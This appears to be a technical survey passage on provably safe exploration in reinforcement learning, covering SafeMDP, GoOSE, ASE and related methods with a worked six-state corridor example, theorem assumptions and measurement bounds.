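A corridor of six states, one unit apart, illustrates the procedure. The true safety values, unknown to the agent, are 2, 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5. The threshold h is 0, so the first five states are safe and the sixth is not. The Lipschitz constant L is 1, the seed set contains only state 1, and the agent can step in either direction. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the confidence multiplier β is 2. For simplicity, the agent learns about each state only from readings taken there. After n readings of a state, the confidence interval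 is their average plus or minus 1/√n.

### One round of SafeMDP

A round begins with the confidence intervals. SafeMDP computes a new interval Qₜ(s) for every state and intersects it with the earlier ones:

Cₜ(s) = Qₜ(s) ∩ Cₜ₋₁(s)

Seed states start with the interval [h, ∞) because the agent already knows they are safe. All other states start with (−∞, ∞). Let lₜ(s) and uₜ(s) be the lower and upper ends of Cₜ(s). As t increases, lₜ(s) never decreases and uₜ(s) never increases.

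Next comes certification. A state s enters the certified safe set Sₜ if, among the states the agent could already enter, there is a state s′ with

lₜ(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

If a single reading at state 1 is exactly 2, the interval there runs from 1 to 3. The lower end minus L times the one-unit distance to state 2 is 0, which is just enough to certify state 2. Sui and colleagues point out that SafeOpt could also certify a state whenever that state's own lower bound is at least h, which makes the algorithm less sensitive to the choice of L. Their proof still works, but the bound on the number of measurements then grows with the total number of states instead of the number the agent can safely reach.

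SafeMDP lets the agent enter a certified state only if the state is also reachable and returnable. The states that meet all three conditions form the set Ŝₜ of accessible states. A state is reachable if a single action leads to it from some state in Ŝₜ₋₁, and returnable if a path leads from it back to Ŝₜ₋₁ through certified states only. To find the returnable states, a computer starts with Ŝₜ₋₁, adds every certified state that has an action leading into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. With N states, this takes at most N repetitions, because a shortest path never visits a state twice.

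The agent then decides where to measure. An expander is an accessible state s for which

uₜ(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

for at least one uncertified state s′. In other words, if the true value at s were as high as its interval allows, learning this would certify a new state. The agent picks the expander with the widest interval, since that is where one noisy reading can teach it most.

Restricting the choice to expanders saves many readings. Suppose the averages in the corridor always equal the true values, and the agent has certified states 1 to 4. The agent could certify state 5 from state 2 only if state 2's value were at least 3, and from state 3 only if state 3's value were at least 2. State 2's upper bound drops below 3 after two readings, and state 3's drops below 2 after five, so nearly all further readings go to state 4. The agent certifies state 5 after about 110 readings in total. If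 it always measured the most uncertain accessible state instead, it would keep all four intervals equally narrow and need about 400 readings.

The agent travels to the chosen expander by the shortest safe path, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm. The path may pass through any certified state, even one that is not yet accessible. For example, four states could form a one-way loop, from A to B to C to D and back to A, where A is the seed and one reading there certifies the rest. B becomes accessible first because it is one step from A and has a certified way back through C and D. If the agent goes to B and next wants to measure at A, it has to pass through D before D counts as accessible, which is harmless because D is certified.

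The agent stops when there are no expanders left, or when the interval at every expander is at most ε wide.

### What the accuracy ε means

The table lists how many readings the agent needs at each state in the corridor to certify the next state. The surplus is the true value minus the one unit that certification requires.

| State measured | True value | Surplus | Readings if the average is exact | Readings that always suffice |
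|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | Never | Never |

The last column requires only that the intervals contain the true values. In the worst case, the true value is at the top of its interval, so the whole interval must be no wider than the surplus.

Since no finite number of noisy readings gives an exact value, Turchetta and colleagues compare their algorithm with an ideal agent that knows the value of every accessible state to within ε. This agent can count on certifying s from s′ only if

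r(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

R(ε) is the set obtained by starting from the seed set and repeatedly adding every state that satisfies this condition and is reachable and returnable, until the set stops growing. With ε = 0.2, the calculation from state 4 gives 1.1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.1, so state 5 is not added and R(0.2) contains only states 1 to 4. With ε = 0.05, the same calculation gives +0.05, so R(0.05) also contains state 5. R(0), the set for perfect measurements, also ends at state 5.

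The extra accuracy requires many more readings. The interval after n readings is 2/√n wide, so the agent needs about 100 readings at a state to reach a width of 0.2, and about 1,600 to reach 0.05. But it can often stop sooner. At state 4, for example, it never needs more than 400 readings, because by then it has certified state 5 and state 4 is no longer an expander.

The agent can count on the set R(ε), but an actual run may certify more states. After 100 readings at state 4, the interval is the average plus or minus 0.1, so its lower bound is at least 1 whenever the average is at least the true value, 1.1. Even with ε = 0.2, the agent therefore has at least an even chance of certifying state 5 before it stops.

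### When safety depends on the action

Turchetta and colleagues handle safety functions that depend on the action as well as the state by adding a state for every state-action pair. An agent that takes action a in state s first moves to an action-state sₐ, whose only action leads to f(s, a). The safety value of sₐ is r(s, a). The algorithm then runs unchanged on the enlarged set of states. With four actions per square, each square of the rover's map becomes five states.

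Suppose one square is 60 centimetres higher than its neighbour. The action-state for driving up has a value of −0.6, which is below the threshold of −0.47, while the one for driving down has a value of +0.6. The safety function therefore makes this step one-way, even though the map allows movement in both directions. If there is no other certified route back up, the rover is not allowed to drive down.

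A difference between two heights is a linear combination of heights, so a Gaussian process over heights also gives a mean and a standard deviation for the height change in every step, and the rover does not need a separate model. With the kernel and the 10-metre prior standard deviation that Turchetta and colleagues chose, the height difference between neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of 0.89 metres before any measurement. A step in a given direction therefore starts with about a 30% chance of being too steep a climb.

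### Why a safe state needs a way back

Suppose the step from state 4 to state 5 is one-way, and the only action in state 5 leads to state 6. After enough readings at state 4, the agent certifies state 5, which it can reach in one step. But the search for returnable states starts from states 1 to 4, and state 6 is outside that set. State 5 therefore stays out of the accessible set even though its value, 0.3, is above the threshold.

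A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why the agent needs to be able to return to safe states if it is always in one. One answer is that, in the corridor, an agent that checked only the threshold would enter state 5 safely, but its next move would take it to a state with a value of −0.5.

But the reviewer had a point, because returnability demands more than safety does. If state 5 also had an action that kept the agent there, the agent could remain at 0.3 forever without breaking the constraint, yet SafeMDP would still exclude the state. Safety alone would only require every accessible state to have some action leading to an accessible state. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), which extends this approach to random transitions, gives the reason for the stronger condition: a guaranteed way back keeps the agent from getting stuck,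 so it can continue to explore. The condition also rules out some safe regions. A rover on a plateau will not descend to a wide, level plain if it cannot climb back, even if it could drive around the plain safely for years.

The agent must also know the way back in advance. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a case with two equally likely environments. A return path exists in both, but it starts with a different action in each, so the agent would know that it could return but not which action to take first. SafeMDP avoids this problem because the transitions are known and the agent must certify every state on the return path before it sets out.

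### The main theorem

The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues assumes the following:

- The set of states is finite, and transitions are deterministic and known.
- The safety function is Lipschitz with constant L, and its RKHS norm is at most B.
- The noise has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, and never exceeds σ in size.
- The seed set is not empty, all its states are safe, and the agent can travel between any two of them without leaving it.
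- The multiplier β comes from SafeMDP's formula, and so grows with B and the information gain γ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the agent's path is safe. The theorem also limits how long exploration takes. Let T be the smallest whole number for which

T / (β²γ) ≥ C · |R(0)| / ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²)

where β and γ are the values after T measurements and |R(0)| is the number of states in R(0). With probability at least 1 − δ, there is a round no later than T at which the accessible set contains all of R(ε) and nothing outside R(0).

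### Why the proof works

With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence interval contains the true value at all times. Given this event, the rest of the argument is deterministic, so the failure probability stays at most δ however many states the agent certifies.

Safety follows by induction. The seed states are safe. If the agent certifies s from a safe state s′, then

h ≤ lₜ(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≤ r(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≤ r(s)

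The first inequality is the certification rule, the second holds because the interval at s′ contains the true value, and the third is the Lipschitz condition. So s is safe too. The agent travels only through certified states, so its whole path is safe.

The agent also always has a path to the next expander. Reachability means that it can get to every accessible state from some seed state through certified states, and returnability means that it can get back to a seed state in the same way. Since the agent can travel between any two seed states, it can travel between any two accessible states.

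To show that the agent makes progress, the proof uses a formula from Srinivas and colleagues for the information in a series of readings:

½ Σ ln(1 + σₜ₋₁²(sₜ)/σ²)

Here σₜ₋₁²(sₜ) is the variance of the prediction at the measured state just before the reading. A reading where the interval is wide adds a lot to the sum, but the sum can never exceed γ. So the squared widths of the intervals at the chosen states sum to at most Cβ²γ over the whole run.

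Sui and colleagues divide a run into stages in which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, the intervals only get narrower and no new expanders appear, so the width at the chosen expander never increases. After n readings in one stage, that width is therefore at most √(Cβ²γ/n). Once n reaches Cβ²γ/ε², every expander has an interval no wider than ε.

Suppose some state in R(ε) is still not accessible at this point. Then some accessible state s′ and some uncertified state s satisfy r(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. The upper bound at s′ is at least r(s′), so s′ is an expander, and its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is therefore at least r(s′) − ε, which is enough to certify s. The same argument applies to every state needed for a path back. So the accessible set either grows or already contains R(ε). It can grow at most |R(0)| times, so the bound in the theorem is |R(0)| times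 the length of a stage.

### What noise costs

The constant C rises steeply with the noise σ, from about 1.7 at σ = 0.1 to 11.5 at σ = 1 and 804 at σ = 10. When σ is large, C is close to 8σ², so doubling σ roughly quadruples C.

C alone exaggerates the effect of noise, because noisier readings carry less information and so γ falls as C rises. For a single state measured 10,000 times, the product Cγ is about 12, 53 and 1,855 for the same three noise levels. Going from σ = 0.1 to σ = 10 therefore multiplies Cγ by about 155, compared with 464 for C alone, even before counting the effect of γ on the multiplier.

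The formula for C assumes a prior variance of at most 1, so C depends on the noise relative to the prior uncertainty. For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues assumed noise of 0.075 metres and a prior standard deviation of 10 metres for the heights. Rescaling to a prior standard deviation of 1 gives σ = 0.0075 and a C of only about 0.8. Here the accuracy ε matters far more than the noise level.

The theorem is of little use for predicting how long exploration will take. One example is the corridor with ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05, noise that is always +0.5 or −0.5, and a kernel that treats all six states as unrelated, which makes γ as large as possible. The theorem then allows about 70 trillion measurements, but 400 readings at state 4 are always enough to certify state 5. Most of the excess comes from the large multiplier β. Even with β fixed at 2, the formula gives about 81,000 measurements, because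 it uses the information gain of the entire run for every stage.

### Which safe states "complete" exploration leaves out

Turchetta and colleagues call exploration complete if the agent ends up classifying all of R(ε) as safe and nothing outside R(0). Many safe states can lie outside R(0). If the corridor had a seventh state with a value of 0.5, the agent would never reach it, because the unsafe sixth state blocks the way. The agent also never enters safe states without a safe return path. States in R(0) but not in R(ε), such as state 5 when ε is 0.2, may or may not end up in the accessible set, depending on the noise.

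Other safe states are left out because the Lipschitz constant describes the steepest possible change. If state 4 had a value of 0.9 instead of 1.1, even perfect measurements could not certify state 5, since the value might fall by a full unit in one step, although it would actually fall by only 0.6. Choosing a larger L for caution can exclude more safe states. The reviewer who asked about the way back also warned that a very high L would slow exploration, and it can even stop exploration altogether. With L = 2, R(ε) for the original corridor contains nothing beyond state 1 for any ε above zero.

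A finer grid can reduce the number of readings needed. Suppose the original corridor had an extra state halfway between states 4 and 5, with a value of 0.7. The agent would then need enough surplus to cover only half a unit at each step. If its averages were exact, it could certify the halfway state with 3 readings at state 4 and then state 5 with 25 readings at the halfway state, instead of taking 100 readings at state 4.

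Sui and colleagues write that no algorithm that learns the function only to within ε can certify anything outside their version of R(ε). This holds if the algorithm extends its knowledge to new states only through the Lipschitz constant L. An agent that also certifies states directly from the Gaussian process may be able to certify states outside that set, because the kernel and the bound B can rule out sudden drops that L alone allows.

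### GoOSE: measuring only what matters for a goal

SafeMDP is designed to learn the whole reachable region, even if the agent only needs to reach one place in it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) to avoid this unnecessary exploration. GoOSE is an add-on to an existing algorithm, called the oracle, which proposes goals without having to guarantee their safety. The oracle might be an optimiser that suggests the next setting to try, or a planner that chooses a destination.

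One of the two sets that GoOSE keeps, the pessimistic set, contains the states that the agent can certify as safe, reach and return from even if every value is at the bottom of its confidence interval. It plays the same role as SafeMDP's accessible set, but GoOSE repeats the expansion until the set stops growing, while SafeMDP expands its set once per round. In a chain of m states where each lower bound is high enough to certify the next state, SafeMDP takes m − 1 rounds to certify the whole chain and GoOSE takes one.

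The optimistic set contains the states that the agent might still be able to certify if every value turned out to be at the top of its interval. Its rule is

uₜ(s′) − L · d(s, s′) − ε ≥ h

together with the same conditions on reaching and returning. GoOSE subtracts ε because the agent will never know the values more accurately than that.

The oracle proposes a goal from the optimistic set. If the goal is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the states whose safety is still undecided, for example by the length of the shortest path from each one to the goal through the optimistic set. It picks the highest-ranked states that a favourable measurement could immediately certify as safe, then finds the accessible states where such a measurement is possible and the confidence interval is still wider than ε. The agent measures at the one with the widest interval.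 GoOSE repeats this until the goal enters the pessimistic set, or drops out of the optimistic set and the oracle has to propose another.

If the goal in the corridor is state 3 and the averages are exact, GoOSE needs only two readings, one at state 1 and one at state 2. SafeMDP would take about 100 more at state 4. If the goal is state 5 and ε is 0.2, GoOSE needs those readings too. After 100 of them, an average of 1.1 or more certifies state 5. If the average is lower, the upper bound at state 4 is below 1.2, and state 5 drops out of the optimistic set. The agent may then give up on a safe goal because noise lowered the average.

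If every undecided state has the same priority, GoOSE measures in the same way as SafeMDP, so its worst case cannot be better in general. Turchetta and colleagues prove that no choice of priorities makes the worst-case bound larger. SafeMDP's proof treats one stage at a time, without using earlier readings, and relies on the agent always measuring the most uncertain expander. The new proof counts the readings at each state over the whole run. After n readings at a state, the interval there is at most √(Cβ²γ/n) wide, whatever the agent measured in between. After Cβ²γ/ε² readings the interval is no wider than ε, and GoOSE never measures that state again. At most |R(0)| states are accessible, so the bound on the total number of measurements is the same as SafeMDP's, whatever the order of measurement.

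The GoOSE theorem guarantees, again with probability at least 1 − δ, that every visited state is safe. It also guarantees that within T measurements the optimistic set lies inside the pessimistic set, and that both contain R(ε) and lie inside R(0). From then on the agent can go to any goal the oracle proposes. Apart from the measurements taken to establish safety, the oracle behaves as if it had started with the safe region.

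GoOSE also needs fewer assumptions about the safety function. It measures distance with the kernel, so the bound B on the RKHS norm is also the Lipschitz constant. The noise only has to be sub-Gaussian, and the multiplier is B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), which is far smaller than SafeMDP's. Putting this multiplier into the formula for T, with B = 3.5, reduces the bound for the corridor from 70 trillion measurements to about 9 million.

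Other papers extend the two sets beyond finite maps. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies them to systems with non-linear dynamics. Its algorithm picks the best-looking location in the optimistic set, explores towards it, and stops once it achieves its objective, even if much of the safe region remains unexplored. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) uses the sets to tune a controller whose performance must never fall below a limit. In an illustrative run, the goal is still outside the pessimistic set after 5 trials. The algorithm reaches the goal at trial 15 and finds the best setting at trial 28.

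### A bound that includes travel

The theorems for SafeMDP and GoOSE bound the number of measurements but not the distance the agent travels between them. A reviewer of SafeMDP worried that the agent might move back and forth between distant parts of the environment, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the most uncertain expander can lead to long journeys.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove a bound that includes travel. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, uses the same rules for certification, reachability and returnability as SafeMDP, but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ of each state. The safety proof is the same induction as before, since all it needs from the model is valid intervals. The estimate is off by at most

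Lλ + a noise term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n

where n is the number of readings within that distance. The Lλ is there because the safety value can differ by that much between a state and the places where the agent took the readings.

The agent explores until every interval in the accessible set is at most 2b wide, where b is a chosen accuracy greater than Lλ. If N nearby readings are enough to narrow the interval at any state to this width, exploration ends after at most D · |S| · N moves. Here |S| is the number of states, and D is the most moves the agent can need to get from one accessible state to another.

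For the corridor, with the same noise and δ, and intervals 0.2 wide, N is about 430 if λ is very small. This gives about 2,600 measurements and 10,000 moves, with a guarantee that holds for all states and times simultaneously. The bound is far below the 9 million from GoOSE's multiplier because the interval at each state depends only on nearby readings, not on the information gain of the whole run.

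The drawback is the term Lλ, which more data cannot reduce. With λ = 1 in the corridor, the agent must always allow for an error of more than 1. If its averages are exact, the lower bound at state 1 never reaches 1, the value needed to certify state 2, so the agent never leaves the seed set. A small λ avoids this, but the agent then learns almost nothing about a state from readings taken elsewhere and has to measure nearly every state separately. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations than methods based on Gaussian processes. In return, each new reading takes a fixed amount of computation, while the computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings.

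## Proofs when the outcomes of actions are random or unknown

SafeMDP works only if the agent knows exactly where each action will take it. But real rovers skid, and nobody knows exactly how a new drone will respond to its controls. Turchetta and colleagues use the safety function to represent all uncertainty about the environment. This works when the action itself may be dangerous, such as a climb that may be too steep, but not when an action may take the agent somewhere it did not intend to go.

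### Which steps of the argument fail

The six states of the corridor in the previous section have safety values of 2, 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5, and the threshold is 0. Suppose that a step to the right has a 5% chance of moving the agent two states instead of one, while a step to the left always works. After enough readings at state 4, SafeMDP correctly certifies state 5 as safe and sends the agent there, but with a 5% chance the agent lands in state 6, which is unsafe.

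The part of the proof about the safety function still holds. The confidence intervals are valid even if the next location is chosen partly at random, as long as it is settled before the noise in the reading occurs, and the Lipschitz condition still shows that state 5 is safe. But the proof no longer shows that the agent travels only through certified states, because an action may lead somewhere other than its certified destination. A fixed list of actions also brings the agent home only if each action has its expected result, so the agent needs a policy that specifies an action after every possible outcome. The number of moves in a journey no longer has a fixed limit.

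If the agent does not know the transition rule, it cannot work out which states it can reach or return from. It then needs statistical confidence about where its actions lead, which the Gaussian process over safety values does not provide.

### Random outcomes with known probabilities

The discrete version of Safe Stochastic Explorer handles the easier case, where outcomes are random but the agent knows their probabilities. Shinde and colleagues keep SafeMDP's Gaussian process and Lipschitz constant, and the agent still certifies states from noisy readings of the safety function. However, the agent may enter a state only if it can arrive and return safely whatever the outcomes of its actions.

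To check for safe return, the algorithm starts with the states it has certified as above the threshold. It looks for those with an action that has some chance of leading into the accessible set and no chance of leading outside the certified states. It adds them to the accessible set and repeats the search until it finds no more. The agent might get home from any state in this set, but an unlucky outcome could still leave it in a certified state with no way home. The algorithm therefore discards all certified states with no way home and repeats the whole search until none remain. From every remaining state, the agent has some chance of getting back and no chance of leaving the set. Since the set is finite, an agent that keeps trying will eventually get back with probability one, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

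Safe arrival means that a state becomes accessible only if some action in an accessible state can lead to it, and the agent can return from every other state that action could lead to.

These conditions can make exploration much slower. Suppose the seed set in the corridor consists of states 1 to 3. Readings at state 3 certify state 4, but the agent may not step right from state 3 because it might slide into state 5, which is not yet certified. It can reach state 4 only by stepping right from state 2 and sliding, which takes 20 attempts on average. Readings at state 4 then certify state 5, after which the agent may step right from state 3. It may never step right from state 4. Shinde and colleagues plan paths by assuming the most likely outcome of each action, and a planner of that kind would not find the route to state 4.

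If the seed set contains only state 1, exploration never starts. A step right from state 1 might end in state 3, two units away. To certify state 3, the agent would need a lower bound of 2 at state 1, which is the true value there.

The conditions depend on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so a one-in-a-million slide would block the same steps as a 5% slide. The advantage is that random movement adds nothing to the failure probability. If the agent uses SafeMDP's formula for the multiplier, then with probability at least 1 − δ every interval holds, and then no sequence of outcomes can take the agent to an unsafe state. In practice, Shinde and colleagues use a fixed multiplier, which does not have this guarantee.

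The version for continuous states has weaker guarantees. It models the outcome of an action with a normal distribution, which assigns some probability to every region, so every action has some chance of leaving the safe set. It also drops the requirement that the agent be able to return safely, because tracking complicated sets in a continuous space is too demanding. The agent may get stuck, although the method still checks the safety of each state the agent plans to enter.

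### Unknown outcomes: learning by analogy

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, by Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, introduced Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) for environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent does not know the transition probabilities. The agent knows the reward of every state-action pair in advance, and a negative reward marks the pair as dangerous. A tightrope walker, for instance, knows that falling is bad, but not which steps may lead to a fall. The reward may still be zero when the walker loses balance.

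What the agent measures is where each action takes it. It sees the next state exactly, and the randomness of the outcomes plays the part that measurement noise plays in SafeMDP. To learn about a pair it has never tried, the agent relies on an analogy with one it has. An engineer supplies an analogy map α, which matches each possible next state of one pair with an equivalent next state of the other. The engineer also supplies a number Δ for every two pairs such that

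Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the tilde marks the second pair, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The left side is the L1 distance between the two distributions. If one action succeeds with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, and its counterpart succeeds with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

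Roderick and colleagues illustrate this with a walker who must cross a rope between two tall buildings and can practise on a rope a few feet off the ground. A state consists of the rope and the walker's position along it. The analogy map matches position x′ on the low rope with position x′ on the high one, and Δ is 0 if the two ropes behave identically.

The agent also needs to know a number τ such that every outcome has either zero probability or a probability of at least τ. Suppose a step forward really succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place, and τ is 0.2. After n steps from the same position on the low rope, the agent compares the observed frequencies with the true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the L1 distance between them is at most

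√(2 [ln(2ᴺ − 2) + ln(1/δ′)] / n)

where N is the number of states and δ′ is the share of the failure probability that ASE gives to this one interval. Once this width is below τ/2, the agent knows exactly which outcomes are possible. A fall that was possible would have a probability of at least 0.2, and if it had never occurred in the data, the frequencies would be off by at least 0.2, which is more than the interval allows. If Δ is 0, the same conclusion carries over to the high rope, where the walker has never set foot.

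Suppose each of the two ropes has five positions and a state for having fallen, for 12 states in total, and the walker can step forward or back. Let δ be 0.05 and let the agent count at most 25,000 trials of each state-action pair. The width then falls below 0.1 after about 5,100 steps from one position. If the ropes differ by up to Δ = 0.05, the agent has to add 0.05 to the width it transfers, so it needs about 20,200 steps to bring the total below 0.1.

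Much of this is slack, because if a fall had a probability of at least 0.2, the chance of 77 steps in a row without one would already be smaller than δ′, which is about 1 in 24 million. ASE uses the wider intervals because it also needs to estimate the probabilities themselves to plan for reward. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound.

The dependence on τ is more serious. If the true chance of a fall were 1 in 100,000 and the engineer had set τ to 0.2, the agent would have about a 95% chance of completing its 5,100 practice steps without falling. It would then wrongly certify the step as free of danger on the high rope. With τ at 0.00001, the formula requires more than 2 trillion practice steps from each position, and even plain counting requires about 1.7 million.

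### Closed and communicating sets

The agent must know the possible outcomes of a step and have a safe action to take after each of them. A set of state-action pairs is closed if every possible next state of every pair in the set has at least one action in the set. An agent that only takes actions from a closed set never has to leave it. ASE calls a set safe if it is closed and contains no pair with a negative reward. A set is communicating if it is closed and the agent can travel from any state in it to any other, with probability one, using only actions in the set.

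To enlarge the safe set, ASE begins with all pairs that have non-negative rewards and widths below τ/2. It removes those that the agent could never reach from the current safe set and those from which it could never return. It then removes any pair that might lead to a state with no remaining safe action. Each removal may affect other pairs, so ASE repeats all three checks until nothing changes. A walker who has practised only the forward step stays off the high rope, because no well-understood action leads back. After also learning to walk backwards on the low rope, the walker can certify the whole route out and back before taking the first step on the high one.

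Roderick and colleagues require a way back for a reason that does not arise in SafeMDP. The SafeMDP agent only has to explore, but ASE must also come close to the highest reward that a safe policy can earn. Suppose the agent entered a small region where it could stay safely forever, but had not yet certified the safe way out. If nothing inside the region resembled the exit, the agent could not practise for it. It would remain safe but might never reach much greater rewards elsewhere.

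### What the guarantee covers and what it requires

With probability at least 1 − δ, an agent running ASE never takes an action with a negative reward, however long it runs. ASE stops counting the outcomes of a state-action pair after a fixed number m of trials, so it computes at most m intervals for each of the |S| · |A| pairs. Giving each interval a failure probability of δ/(2|S||A|m) keeps the total failure probability to at most δ/2, without the betting argument behind the multipliers for Gaussian processes. The other half of δ covers the chance that the agent takes unusually long to learn.

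The theorem also limits the number of steps on which the agent's expected future reward falls more than ε short of that of the best safe policy. The limit is polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/τ, and two quantities describing how far ahead the agent looks and how long it takes to travel. This kind of guarantee is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

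For all this, the agent needs to have in advance:

- the reward of every state-action pair
- a seed set of pairs that is safe and communicating
- the analogy map, and a valid Δ for every two pairs
- the minimum probability τ.

The theorem's strongest assumption about the environment is that every safe pair just outside the current safe set has a path back to the set on which each pair has a counterpart inside the set at a distance of at most τ/4. In the tightrope example, the low rope provides these counterparts. Without this assumption the agent would still be safe, but it might stop expanding the safe set too early to find the best policy.

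Another assumption is that the agent can travel between any two states of a communicating set in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions. A corridor would violate this if every action were more likely to take the agent backwards than forwards. Roderick and colleagues instead give the example of a corridor where every move goes left or right with equal probability, but such a walk crosses n states in about n² steps, which is polynomial and so doesn't violate the assumption.

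Unlike SafeMDP, this method doesn't require the engineer to supply the transition rule, but the engineer has to specify where the immediate dangers are and which situations resemble each other. Setting Δ too small has the same effect as setting the Lipschitz constant too small. If the high rope sways in the wind and the engineer has set Δ to 0, practice on the low rope produces a narrow interval around the wrong probabilities for the high rope.

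### Continuous states with known dynamics

ASE counts the outcomes of individual actions, which is impossible for a car or a drone that never returns to exactly the same state. Methods for continuous systems again use Gaussian processes. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* covers the case closest to SafeMDP, in which the agent knows a differential equation for its motion and takes noisy readings of an unknown safety function. The agent certifies states where the lower bound on this function is above the threshold, and travels only along paths that stay within the certified states and end in a region known to be safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system is safe at every moment, including between measurements.

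The bound on the number of measurements is simpler than SafeMDP's. The agent may measure at any certified state that it can reach and return from, as long as the interval there is at least ε wide. Each such reading adds at least ε² to the sum of squared widths, which, as in SafeMDP's proof, can never exceed Cβ²γ. The number n of measurements therefore satisfies

n / (β²γ) ≤ C / ε²

This bound, unlike SafeMDP's, has no factor of |R(0)|, so it does not increase when an engineer divides the same terrain into a finer grid. With the corridor's numbers and GoOSE's multiplier, leaving out the factor of 5 reduces the bound from 9 million measurements to about 1.5 million.

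The proof that exploration is complete also differs. When the agent stops, every confidence interval in the region it can explore is less than ε wide. At the edge of the certified set the lower bound equals the threshold, so the upper bound there is less than ε above it. A path on which the true safety value stays at least ε above the threshold therefore cannot cross that edge, so the certified set already contains every place the agent could reach and return from along such paths.

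This argument only applies to systems that can approach the edge and turn back. The paper gives the example of a pendulum that can only rotate anticlockwise. It has to get close to an obstacle to learn about it, but by then it can no longer avoid a collision. The algorithm would still keep the pendulum safe by keeping it away from the obstacle, but it could no longer guarantee complete exploration. Cars, wheeled robots and drones can generally approach the edge and turn back.

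### Learning the dynamics while staying safe

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reverses what is known and unknown. The agent knows the constraints, such as the positions of obstacles and the limits of its motors, but not how it will move. After every action it observes its next state, which equals f(x, u) plus noise, where x is the current state, u is the control input and f is the unknown function. The noise never exceeds a known limit η. A separate Gaussian process models each component of f, and each component's RKHS norm has an assumed bound. The multiplier is the determinant form from the discussion of noise, with δ divided by the number of components.

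The plausible models are all the functions that lie inside the intervals everywhere. The agent certifies a policy for the next stretch of time only if, under every plausible model and every possible value of the noise, the policy keeps the system within its constraints and leaves it in a known safe region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics are among the plausible models, and the system then satisfies its constraints at all times. The run is one continuous trajectory, so nobody has to return the drone to the start.

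Unlike in SafeMDP, the agent may not reach the state it sets out to measure. In the method of Prajapat and colleagues, the agent looks among the certified policies for one that leads to a poorly understood state under at least one plausible model. If the real trajectory stays close to the plan, the agent takes the intended measurement. If it strays, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has just collected data there.

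Noise limits how well this works, because a trajectory can also stray by chance. If a single step can multiply the distance between two nearby states by at most L, a model with an error of at most e per step can be wrong after h steps by at most

(e + η)(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

For L = 1.1, 20 steps, and e and η both equal to 0.01, this is 1.15, more than a hundred times the error in one step. For L = 0.9, it is 0.18. More data can reduce e but not η, so the user cannot choose an accuracy finer than a certain multiple of the noise limit. In the models with an unknown safety function, by contrast, the agent can average away noise by repeating a measurement, because the noise affects only the reading and not where the agent ends up.

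The number of exploration rounds has a bound of the same form as before, with a constant that grows with trajectory length. By the end, the agent has certified essentially every policy that would satisfy the constraints with a margin ε, provided that a continuous series of safe policies connects it to one that was already certified. An agent driving a racing car cannot find a safe way of taking a corner if every gradual change towards it passes through policies that crash. A second theorem covers an agent that explores only as far as its task requires. Its final policy has a reward within a fixed multiple of ε of the best in the connected set, but the theorem also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe region accurately.

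### Certifying whole policies

Checking a policy against every plausible model is usually impossible, because there are infinitely many. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead check it against a finite number M of models, which they draw at random from the Gaussian process before collecting any data. After each episode, they compute new confidence intervals from the observed transitions and clip every model to fit inside them. The agent may use a policy only if its expected total cost under each of the M models is at most d − c, where d is the limit and c is a safety margin.

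The proof requires that at least one of the models be close to the truth, within a distance ζ everywhere. The algorithm does not need to know which one, because the policy has to satisfy the limit in all of them. The margin c covers the remaining difference. The required number of models is

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where D is the number of components of the state, B is the usual bound on the norm, and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random draw with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Suppose D = 4, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and that probability is 0.7%, which makes φ equal to 5. The formula then requires about 4 trillion models.

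In most applications ζ would have to be so small that the probability is far lower than 0.7%. The margin is

c = ζ√D · T²C / σ

for an episode of T steps, a maximum cost of C per step and random disturbances with standard deviation σ. It has to be smaller than the amount by which the initial safe policy stays under the limit. With T = 100, C = 1, σ = 0.1 and an initial policy that is 1 unit under the limit, ζ must be below 0.000005. Smaller disturbances make the requirement stricter, which seems backwards. The reason is that the proof compares the distributions of trajectories under two models, and random disturbances blur the difference between them.

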